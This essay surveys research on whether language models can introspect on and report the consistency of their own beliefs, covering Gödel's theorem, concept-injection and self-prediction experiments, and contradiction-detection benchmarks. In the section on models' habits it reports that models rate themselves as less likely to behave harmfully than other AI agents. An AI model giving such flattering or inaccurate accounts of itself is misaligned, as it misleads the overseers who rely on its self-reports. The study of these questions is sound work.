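Logicians have studied a stricter version of the question by asking whether a formal mathematical theory can prove its own consistency. Such a theory consists of axioms that a computer can recognise and everything that follows from them. Kurt Gödel found a way to give every sentence and every proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about whole numbers. "This theory is consistent" becomes the claim that no number is the code of a proof that 0 = 1.

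His second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any consistent formal theory that contains a certain amount of arithmetic. No such theory can prove its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a textbook, gives a proof that runs roughly as follows:

1. Gödel constructed a sentence, G, that the theory proves to be equivalent to "this theory does not prove G".
2. Suppose the theory proves G. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that the theory's arithmetic can reproduce, so the theory also proves "this theory proves G". By step 1, it proves the opposite too. So only an inconsistent theory can prove G.
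3. The theory contains enough arithmetic to reproduce step 2. It therefore proves "if this theory is consistent, it does not prove G", which by step 1 amounts to "if this theory is consistent, then G".
4. If the theory also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

An inconsistent theory, by contrast, proves everything, including its own consistency, for the same reason that the two statements about the train imply that the Moon is cheese. In terms of Bayes' rule, 0% of the consistent theories covered by the theorem prove their own consistency and 100% of the inconsistent ones do, so anyone who found such a proof would know for certain that the theory was inconsistent. The textbook adds that even if consistent theories could prove their own consistency, such a proof would be no reason to trust them, because an inconsistent theory would have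 one too.

The theorem depends on what "consistent" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes J. Barkley Rosser's notion of proof, which disregards a proof of a statement if a proof of its negation has a smaller code number. A theory can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in Rosser's sense. But 0 = 1 could also lack such a proof in an inconsistent theory, if a proof that 0 ≠ 1 has a smaller code number. A model's claim to be "consistent" may be similarly weak if, for example, it means only that the model usually gives the same answers.

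Gödel's theorem also leaves open whether someone can prove a theory's consistency from outside it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen did this for Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, using a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. The principle extends ordinary step-by-step reasoning about whole numbers to a much longer ordering. How reassuring such a proof is depends on its assumptions. The textbook notes that proving ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, consistent in a stronger theory would hardly satisfy someone who doubted ZFC, since they would have even more reason to doubt the stronger theory. Gentzen's principle is easier to accept, and the encyclopedia reports that even mathematicians who are sceptical of full set theory can accept it.

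### Where the analogy with a language model fails

A consistent language model can truthfully report that its beliefs are consistent. If a model's only stated beliefs were "Joan is sitting" and "my beliefs are consistent", for example, the second would be true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits what a theory can prove, and a model can assert things without proving them.

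A language model also doesn't assert everything that follows from what it has asserted. A model that contradicts itself about blackbirds' wings does not go on to assert that 0 = 1, and it might answer either "yes" or "no" when asked whether its beliefs are consistent. The percentages of 0 and 100 therefore do not carry over to language models.

The theorem applies more closely to an idealised believer who knows arithmetic and accepts everything that follows from their beliefs. Even then, according to the textbook's discussion of a person's mathematical beliefs, the person must not only think "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" but also know exactly which statements they believe, so that the claim is about that particular set. No chatbot has an exact list of its own stated beliefs.

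Gödel's theorem does not prevent outsiders from checking whether a finite list of a model's statements in propositional logic is consistent. A sceptic can verify a certificate of consistency for such a list without accepting any stronger axioms. The textbook's remark about inconsistent theories does apply to models, but it follows from Bayes' rule and does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

### What would make a report informative

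A report can be useful even if the believer has no insight into its own beliefs, as long as someone else can check it. Suppose a model replies, "I told you that Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, and also that he was born in February 1902." The user can find both statements in the conversation and check the arithmetic. One real conflict is enough to show that the model's statements are inconsistent, however unreliable its other reports are. Smith's demand that the reviewer identify some errors is reasonable for the same reason.

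A system's report that it found no conflicts is worth more if its search would probably have found one had any existed. Suppose again that 10% of systems are consistent. Each system searches its recorded answers for conflicts, and users discard any false alarms. If the search finds a real conflict in 80% of the inconsistent systems, a report of "none found" raises the probability of consistency from 10% to about 36%. If it finds one in only half of them, the probability rises to about 18%. Testers can estimate the success rate by planting contradictions, though a rate measured on simple conflicts may not apply to complicated ones.

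For a limited set of beliefs, a model could also support its claim of consistency with a certificate, such as a map for beliefs about the distances between villages. The user could check the map against the stated distances, so it wouldn't matter whether the model drew it by examining its beliefs or by guessing.

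## Whether introspective reports reach a model's beliefs

When nobody can check a model's report about its beliefs, the report's value depends on whether those beliefs helped cause it. Experiments since 2024 have tested whether models' internal states affect their reports, but mostly with reports about things much simpler than consistency, such as a preference or a single planted concept.

### Four definitions of introspection

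*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) uses the least demanding definition. It counts a report as introspective if the report accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause it. Google's Gemini failed this test when Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done, so they attributed the description to imitation of human writers. A model also can't read its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but it can guess it from how eccentric its own text is. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct guess made this way as a minimal case of introspection.

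Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like showing someone a thermometer reading taken while they slept. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. For a report to count as introspection, they require privileged access, meaning that the model's method must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equal or less computing. To test this, they asked four OpenAI and Google models for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at various sampling temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and no better than chance.

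Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspection. The report must describe the model's internal state accurately. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. The state must influence the report internally, which excludes a model that learns about itself by reading its own output. Finally, the model must register that it is in the state before reporting it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. Lindsey would not count the answer as introspection if the model begins "I am thinking about" and continues with "love" only because that word has become likely.

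The fourth condition is the hardest to test, and it is central to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). Singh and colleagues call it second-order computation, meaning that the model must have a representation that is about another of its representations. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold might be right every time without representing the activations as its own. They admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, and they think researchers will eventually need evidence from inside the model as well as from its answers.

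These definitions differ even on an ordinary report such as "I believe that Paris is the capital of France". A model can produce it through transparency, by considering France rather than itself. The report then meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition if whatever makes the model answer "Paris" also produces the report. It doesn't meet Song and colleagues' definition, because an outsider can learn the same thing just as easily by asking "What is the capital of France?" A tester who only wants to know what a model will state about France therefore gains nothing from introspection, which would be useful only if it revealed something that direct questions do not.

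### Predicting answers and reporting preferences

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, looked for knowledge of this kind in models' predictions of their own behaviour. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its answer would be if it had to complete a certain sentence. They then gave it the sentence in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained the models further, or fine-tuned them, on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on sets of questions it had not trained on rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

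More importantly, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was trained on the same examples and was generally the stronger model. When the researchers trained a model further to change its behaviour, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour without any new training in prediction.

This is good evidence that the models used something other than the examples, but it may not have been introspection in any strong sense. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally working out their answer and then reading off its second character. Anyone who can run the model can do the same by giving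 it the sentence and reading its answer. The models also struggled to predict properties of longer outputs such as stories.

Preferences are closer to beliefs, and Singh and colleagues regard a preference experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters who had to choose between things like flats or refrigerators, and randomly set how much weight each character gave to five features, such as price or noise. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on examples of the characters' choices without ever stating the weights, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they had weighted each feature. The reports correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match. Models without this training could not guess the weights, so common sense doesn't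 explain the result.

The reports were far from exact, but training the models to report accurately raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for characters and choices that the training had not covered. However, Plunkett and colleagues note that a model might be retrieving a learned fact about its preferences rather than observing how it decides. A person can know that they dislike noise without noticing that dislike influence their choice of refrigerator.

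Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, investigated whether reports and choices have a common cause. They repeated the training on Qwen3 32B and saved copies along the way. An early copy's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. A model can therefore act reliably on a preference that it describes badly. In a later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

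From these two copies, the researchers built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and, separately, to its reports. They measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical. Similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

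This is the most direct evidence so far that some self-reports are grounded in what they describe, and the method doesn't require anyone to understand the report. But it separates accurate from inaccurate reporters only as groups. The accurate reporters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an accurate model one standard deviation below average would score 0.08, the same as a typical inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some of these low scorers may give correct reports that aren't grounded. The preferences were also unusually simple, with five numbers for each character, and the researchers already knew the correct answers.

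### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey inserted thoughts into a model himself so that he didn't have to work out what it was thinking. To represent dust, for example, he recorded the model's activations in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its activations, added a concept's representation on some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

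Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best Anthropic models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials with the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Sometimes the injected concept affected a model's answer even though the model didn't report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, a model denied detecting anything and added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

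With these figures, a "yes" is strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" does little to rule one out. Suppose half of all trials include an injection, and the model says "yes" on a fifth of those and never otherwise. After a "no", the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to 44%. A model that reports noticing no contradiction among its beliefs is also answering "no", and nobody has measured how often it would notice one.

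A model may also notice that something has changed without knowing what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but its rate of correct identification did not exceed 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Some of the detections are also doubtful, since with one of the better settings Qwen said 29% of the time that it detected a feeling of having hands.

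Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models have a real signal that something is unusual, but that the signal doesn't indicate what it is, and the models work that out by other means. If so, the signal would be little help in finding contradictions. Whether two beliefs contradict each other depends on their content, and a contradiction that has been in a model since training may not be unusual in a way the signal would detect.

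Singh and colleagues doubt that the signal is specific to the model's internal states. They added trials in which they told the model in the text that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classed these trials as injections. When the researchers added a third option, attributing the oddity to the text, the models still could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularities. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to make the distinction.

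*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that is harder to pass in this way. Each prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing, and the model had to give the label or answer "none" with the first token it wrote. Three small open models found the right place in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten words. The models did not succeed when the researchers instead injected random numbers of the same overall size or wrote the concept into the text.

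The researchers also traced how the models produced their answers. Attention is divided among many units called heads. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% or 4% of all heads, largely controlled whether the model reported a place at all. One or two heads in a later layer largely controlled which place it named. When the researchers gave the first group activations from an injection at one word and the later heads activations from an injection at another, the models usually named the place that matched the later heads' activations.

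The success rates somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Llama 3.1 8B also named a location in an average of 37% of trials without an injection. But the experiment shows that information about an internal change can reach a report by an identifiable route. Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, provided the report meets Lindsey's conditions. Their dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. Neither side has shown that the same heads respond to two conflicting beliefs.

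### Reporting how strongly competing answers are encoded

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, came closer to that question. They gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. They attributed the statement either to Encyclopedia Britannica or to an anonymous Reddit post. The model reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers measured how strongly its activations encoded "Paris" and "New York" during this reasoning.

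To do this, they copied the activations from one layer at one point in the reasoning into a separate run of the same model. There, the copied activations replaced those for "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentioned Paris, that point scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. An answer's "belief dominance" is its average score over many layers and points. Subtracting New York's belief dominance from Paris's shows which answer is encoded more strongly.

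The measure changed with the text in sensible ways. In Gemma 3 27B, the median difference between the true and the false answer was 0.45 when the question stood alone and −0.35 after a bare false assertion. It was −0.22 when the false claim came from Reddit and −0.40 when it came from the encyclopedia. In Llama 3.3 70B, the difference fell less after the bare assertion, from 0.61 to 0.21, so the true answer stayed ahead. The difference also predicted the final answer 90% of the time, compared with 73% for counting how often the written reasoning mentioned each answer.

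The encoding also helped cause the answer. When the researchers strengthened the losing answer in the activations, the balance between the two final answers moved in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases. Strengthening it slightly more reversed the final answer 28% of the time, compared with less than 5% for random noise.

They then tested whether models could report these levels. They sorted each answer's scores into low, medium and high, and showed the model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3. The instructions described the label only as the activation of the model's "brain" and didn't explain the numbers. The model then had to label new questions by how strongly one answer was encoded, not by which answer was ahead. Gemma and Llama were right between 42% and 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On a second task, about what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The bee landed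 on the flower because it wanted pollen", Llama's accuracy was only 34% to 35%.

Two further tests checked whether the models were guessing from the text. In one, Gemma and Llama each predicted their own levels and the other's in 356 cases where the levels differed. Both were better at predicting their own. In the other, the researchers left the text unchanged and injected the false answer into the activations. Gemma then rated the false answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Injecting an unrelated belief made little difference.

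Singh and colleagues challenged the main result with a much simpler predictor. They trained small classifiers on nothing but the lists of numbers that stand for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model's first layer has processed them. The classifiers never saw the question or the false claim, so they had no sign that two answers were in conflict. They still matched or beat the models:

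| What was predicted | Model's own reports | Classifier given two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers in the table saw the names of the subject and the false answer. Their results show that the names alone contain enough information to do as well as the models did. They don't show that the classifiers are better learners, because the classifiers learned from up to 450 examples and the models from only 30. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers used something as simple as how common a name is, since models recall facts about well-known things more firmly. A model could use the same clue without consulting its own state.

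Singh and colleagues tested an earlier experiment of this type more directly. In that experiment, a model could accurately predict the labels that a classifier assigned based on the model's activations. They retrained the classifier on shuffled labels, so that it still measured something definite in the activations but nothing that a reader could infer from the text. The model's accuracy then dropped to nearly what it would have got by always choosing the more common label. At least in that setting, the model could report on its activations only when the answer could be inferred from the text.

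The main part of the rebuttal does not discuss the finding that each model predicts itself better than the other. That finding is some evidence of self-knowledge, but it is open to the same objection as the result from Binder and colleagues. Names that are familiar to Gemma may be less familiar to Llama, so each could use its own sense of familiarity and do better on its own levels. Singh and colleagues do discuss the injections, replying that if the model computes its label from the two names, an injection that alters its representation of a name will alter the label too. This seems right. The injections show that the report depends on the activations, which is true of everything a language model writes.

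Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence about contradictions, because belief dominance doesn't measure what a model holds to be true. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the response, and "not Paris" counts towards Paris. A model that reasons "the user says New York, but it is Paris" may encode both cities strongly and still state only one, in which case its stated beliefs are consistent.

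The researchers also looked for signs that models track such conflicts. They scored the conflict at each point in the reasoning by multiplying the two levels together and then by one minus the gap between them. Levels of 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.36, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.018. When instructed to trust the user, Llama adopted the false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When instructed to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the false answer in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict ones. Llama therefore followed the instructions more closely when the conflict was greater, as one would expect if it could detect the conflict. But it never reported a conflict, and both answers concerned the same question in the same context.

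### What models report about their habits

Users who ask a model about its consistency want to know how it behaves across many conversations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-reports of this general kind on nine sets of behavioural tests and 12 model configurations. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user pushes back. They asked the model to predict these rates and checked whether its predictions were higher for subjects where the true rates were higher.

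The model's predictions of its own behaviour were mostly inaccurate. When it saw only a description of the situation, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.04. Showing it the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But its answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its own behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35.

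The models seem to predict their own behaviour from a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, with a bias in their own favour. They predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by an average of 15 percentage points when given only a description. Self-reports from newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better than those from small ones, though the margin of error allows for a modest improvement.

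These results don't contradict the more positive ones, because the reports are about different things. A planted concept, or the second character of an answer, is present in the activations while the model responds. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, as an interpretation and not a finding, that a rate of behaviour across many conversations isn't represented in any single run, so the model can't read it there. If they are right, the same applies to consistency, because whether answers agree across thousands of conversations also depends on all of those conversations together.

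### Perfect access to single beliefs

Suppose a future model had perfect access to each of its beliefs and always answered correctly when asked whether it believed a statement. A tester could ask it about the 26 statements in the age cycle, from "A is older than B" to "Z is older than A", and it would correctly report that it believed each one. None of these reports would mention a contradiction, so someone would still have to consider the statements together to see that they can't all be true.

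If a model had perfect access to its beliefs, a tester would not need BonJour's presumption for any statement they thought to ask about, and could pass the resulting list to a solver. But even if each report were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, all 26 would be right only 77% of the time. In nearly all the other cases the list would look consistent, because reversing even one of the statements breaks the cycle.

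Examining a single belief would not reveal the contradiction, because a contradiction is a relation between beliefs. A model might believe that Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. That belief conflicts with his being born in 1902 but not with his being born in 1907, and it could be exactly the same whichever year the model believed. To report the conflict, the model would first need some process that compared the two beliefs and left a trace of the result, which introspection could then pick up.

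In the experiment on competing answers, both answers became active largely because the prompt placed the false one right next to a question about the true one. The question "Are your beliefs consistent?" doesn't mention Costa, and the activations depend on the text in front of the model, so there is little reason to expect both his age and his birth date to become active, let alone thousands of other pairs. A model that reasoned at length could recall some of its beliefs and compare them, but it would then be doing its own consistency check, with the same limits as a check done by anyone else.

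A developer could also run the checks and train the model to report the result. The report might then be accurate without any introspection. But Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the models' self-reports partly described how they had behaved before. Training a model to report that its beliefs are consistent could change some of those beliefs, so the developer would have to check them again.

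## How well models judge their own consistency

A language model can find a contradiction in its prompt without introspection, by comparing the statements as it would any other text. If the prompt gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 and a birth date that conflicts with it, noticing the conflict takes only subtraction. The conflict is harder to find if the model gave the age to one user and the birth date to another, because neither conversation contains both. Someone then has to collect the answers and show them to the model, or ask it to predict whether they agree. Judging whether all of its beliefs are consistent is harder still, because nobody has collected all the answers to compare.

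### Conflicts in the prompt

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave ten models descriptions of a fictional map. Each statement gave one place's position relative to another, such as five units east and two units north, and the statements could not all be true. The models had to give the direction from one place to another, or answer "inconsistent" if they detected a contradiction. o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, detected it in 99% of 380 trials, and GPT-4o in only 15%. o4-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, but it detected the contradiction in only 58% of trials. The small open model Llama 3 8B did worst, at 9%.

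There were as many statements as places, one more than needed to link the places in a chain. The contradiction therefore probably ran around a loop, as in the age cycle, and a model could find it only by adding up the steps and seeing that they didn't lead back to the start. That would make 99% impressive, but every trial may have used the same map, since the study's fictional maps had 20 places and there are exactly 380 ways to ask for the direction from one of 20 places to another. Lin and colleagues also report this test only for contradictory maps, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%.

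*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) reports much worse results from 16 open models. In a simplified version of the test, a model is told that A implies B, B implies C, and so on up to F, that A is true, and that C is false. It is then asked whether F is true. Since A is true, the rules make C true, which contradicts the last premise, and the researchers accepted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Six of the seven instruction-tuned models, which gave short, direct answers, never chose it. The seventh, Mistral Small 3.2, chose it once in 320 trials. All seven had followed chains of 128 rules without a mistake when there was no contradiction. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5% on the contradictory chains.

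The zeros don't prove that the models missed the contradiction. The prompt listed the answers "True", "False" and "Indeterminate" but included no instruction to choose "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. "True" is defensible because in standard logic contradictory premises imply every statement. A model could have noticed the problem with C and still answered "True" because that answer follows from the rules. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted the labels differently.

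Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. The largest instruction-tuned model in the November study had 27 billion weights and ran on a single consumer graphics card. Unlike Islam and colleagues, Lin and colleagues invited models to report contradictions, which could explain much of the gap between 99% and zero. o4-mini's success makes it likely that stronger reasoning models can also find short, explicit contradictions when told to look for them, but it doesn't show how often they would notice one in a long document without being asked.

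### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

A model may be able to recognise a conflict and still not mention it. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five models pairs of opposed personas, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse one, and told them to adopt both equally. Sometimes they asked directly whether the two personas were compatible. Otherwise they gave the models ordinary tasks, such as answering whether to bet a day's income at the horse races. Another language model then sorted the responses:

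| What the response did | Asked directly | During a task |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the personas were incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentioned only a tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| Mentioned no conflict | 4% | 50% |

The models usually settled the conflict anyway. In 45% of responses they followed one persona and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of those leaned towards one persona.

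Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' failure to mention the conflict during tasks can't be due only to an inability to recognise it. That seems right, but the models may still not have noticed the conflict during the task, because the direct question draws attention to it. All eight pairs of personas were opposed, so some of the 96% that reported a conflict might have reported one between any two personas. The models were also small or mid-sized, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

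These models left out conflicts that they could identify when asked, so a user who gets no warning can't conclude that the model found no conflict. Personas are instructions rather than beliefs, but the same caution applies to contradictory facts.

### Asserting something and believing it

A different kind of conflict can arise between what speakers assert and what they report believing. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true at once, so the sentence is logically consistent. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and here the speaker goes on to deny that belief.

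In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models (11 open models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5) connect assertion and belief in this way. The researchers told each model that Robin had sincerely said, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether this made sense. Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than harmless ones ending in "but that's okay", and more often than contradictions ending in "but it isn't". People rank the three kinds in the same order.

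The models took context into account rather than just reacting to a familiar string of words. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin isn't asserting that the gate is closed, so adding "but I don't believe that" makes sense. This change raised the models' acceptance of the sentence by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. It raised acceptance of the harmless sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

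Zheng and colleagues also asked the models how likely Robin was to say various things in different situations. In one, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it. Nearly all the models expected Robin to say that it wasn't safe, which fits the rule "assert only what you believe" better than "assert only what your evidence supports". But when the researchers asked what situation Robin might be in when saying "p, but I don't believe p", many models accepted situations in which they had earlier said Robin would never say it. These mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first.

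The models therefore treat assertion and belief as linked but don't apply the link consistently. Some may be recalling philosophical discussions of Moore's paradox. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

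All of these questions were about Robin, so the study didn't test whether a model's own assertions match its reports of what it believes. A model could tell a user that Paris is the capital of France and then, when asked whether it believes this, reply that it is a computer program with no beliefs. The two statements are logically compatible, so a check for contradictions wouldn't detect the mismatch. But a tester who relied on the model's self-reports to learn its beliefs would get a different answer from one who relied on its assertions.

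### Judging answers from separate conversations

A model that is good at finding contradictions in its prompt can still contradict itself across conversations. Lin and colleagues asked models to compare the birth dates of 20 historical figures, two people at a time, and scored how far the answers were from fitting a single timeline, with 0% meaning that they all fit. o4-mini scored 14.7% and GPT-4o 13.7%. On the release dates of books and films, o4-mini scored 14.7% and GPT-4o 4.2%. So o4-mini, which almost always noticed the contradictory map, was no more consistent in its own answers than GPT-4o, which usually missed it.

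*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can judge the agreement between such answers, using number sequences with more than one reasonable continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 could continue with 19 if the rule is to add 4 each time, or with 15 if the rule is to multiply 2, 3, 4 and 5 by 3 and then change the last two binary digits of each result to 1. The multiplication gives 6, 9, 12 and 15, which become 7, 11, 15 and 15 after the change.

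The researchers asked a model for the next number in a sequence in one context and for the sequence's rule, as a line of code, in another. They set the temperature to zero and listed the permitted kinds of rule in both prompts. They counted the answers as consistent if the stated rule produced both the original sequence and the number the model had added. A model that answered 19 in one context and gave the binary rule in the other was inconsistent, although each answer was correct by itself.

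In the test, the oldest of three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, gave consistent answers 67% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 75% and GPT-4 82%. The researchers estimate that choosing at random among the valid answers would have produced consistent answers between 9% and 15% of the time. Explicitly asking the models for a matching number and rule made little difference.

In a third context, Bartsch and colleagues showed each model its extended sequence and its rule and asked whether the two were consistent. The two weaker models answered "yes" more often than their answers agreed, so they overestimated their consistency. GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three but answered "yes" too rarely, so it underestimated its consistency. The researchers conclude that the models could not assess the consistency of their own answers.

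This conclusion is limited because the prompt never told the model that the sequence and rule were its own, so the test was another case of finding a conflict in the prompt. The worked examples showed a bare "Y" or "N", which encouraged the models to answer without writing out the calculation. GPT-4's mistakes may therefore have come from bad arithmetic rather than a tendency to underestimate its own consistency. A modern reasoning model could probably do much better by working out the sequence step by step.

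The comparison also used overall rates, which can hide errors in individual judgements. Suppose 82 of 100 pairs of answers agree and a model labels 82 as agreeing. The rates would match even if the model had mislabelled all 18 pairs that disagree and 18 that agree, making 36 of its 100 judgements wrong.

Telling a model that it is judging its own work might make the results worse. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models without reasoning training often failed to correct errors in their own output, but corrected the same errors when the prompt presented them as coming from elsewhere. The average "blind spot rate" was 64.5%. The experiment tested errors rather than contradictions, but a model might also be less likely to point out a conflict between two answers if they are presented as its own.

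No later study found so far repeats the comparison between actual and self-judged consistency with newer models. The closest, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It asked a model to produce something that met a condition, then asked the same model in a second call whether the result met it. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was the right answer, then answered the new question. It sometimes chose a different answer.

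On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged a single example they had given of a concept, but only 0.60 when they judged a list of examples. For a yes-or-no question, 0.60 means that the model's judgement matched its original output 80% of the time. Newer models therefore still sometimes reject their own work. We can't tell from the score whether they were right to, because the mistake could be in either the original output or the later judgement. The test measures how well a model's two uses of a concept agree, not how accurately the model judges that agreement.

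On medical questions, models that agreed with themselves more were also more likely to repeat mistakes that physicians had confirmed, so agreement wasn't a sign of reliability either. Mancoridis and Hitzig found this association even after accounting for the models' benchmark scores. One possible explanation is that a model with a firm misunderstanding uses it both to answer and to check the answer.

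A reader can also judge consistency by predicting whether an answer will recur, without seeing the model's other answers. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a test in which readers saw a question, the answer from OLMo-3-7B-Think and everything the model had written before answering. They estimated how often the model would give the same answer if it ran again. A forecaster trained to make such predictions was more accurate overall than two readers without that training. The text must therefore contain some information about how stable an answer is, and an outsider can learn to find it.

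### Stated confidence and agreement across contexts

If models could judge well how firmly they hold an answer, their stated confidence should help separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) compared stated confidence with how stable the answer is when the context changes. They asked 16 models each question 30 times, then another 30 times with an irrelevant sentence in front, such as "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They measured how much the answers changed between the two conditions, and separately asked the models how confident they were.

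The table shows how often each method gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give 50%. The middle column uses only the agreement among repeated answers to an unchanged question.

| Type of question | Stated confidence | Same question repeated | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 54% | 64% | 72% |
| Arithmetic | 53% | 86% | 92% |
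| High-school statistics | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Long factual answers | 50% | 86% | 87% |
| Computer code | 53% | 81% | 85% |
| Short factual answers | 49% | 79% | 82% |

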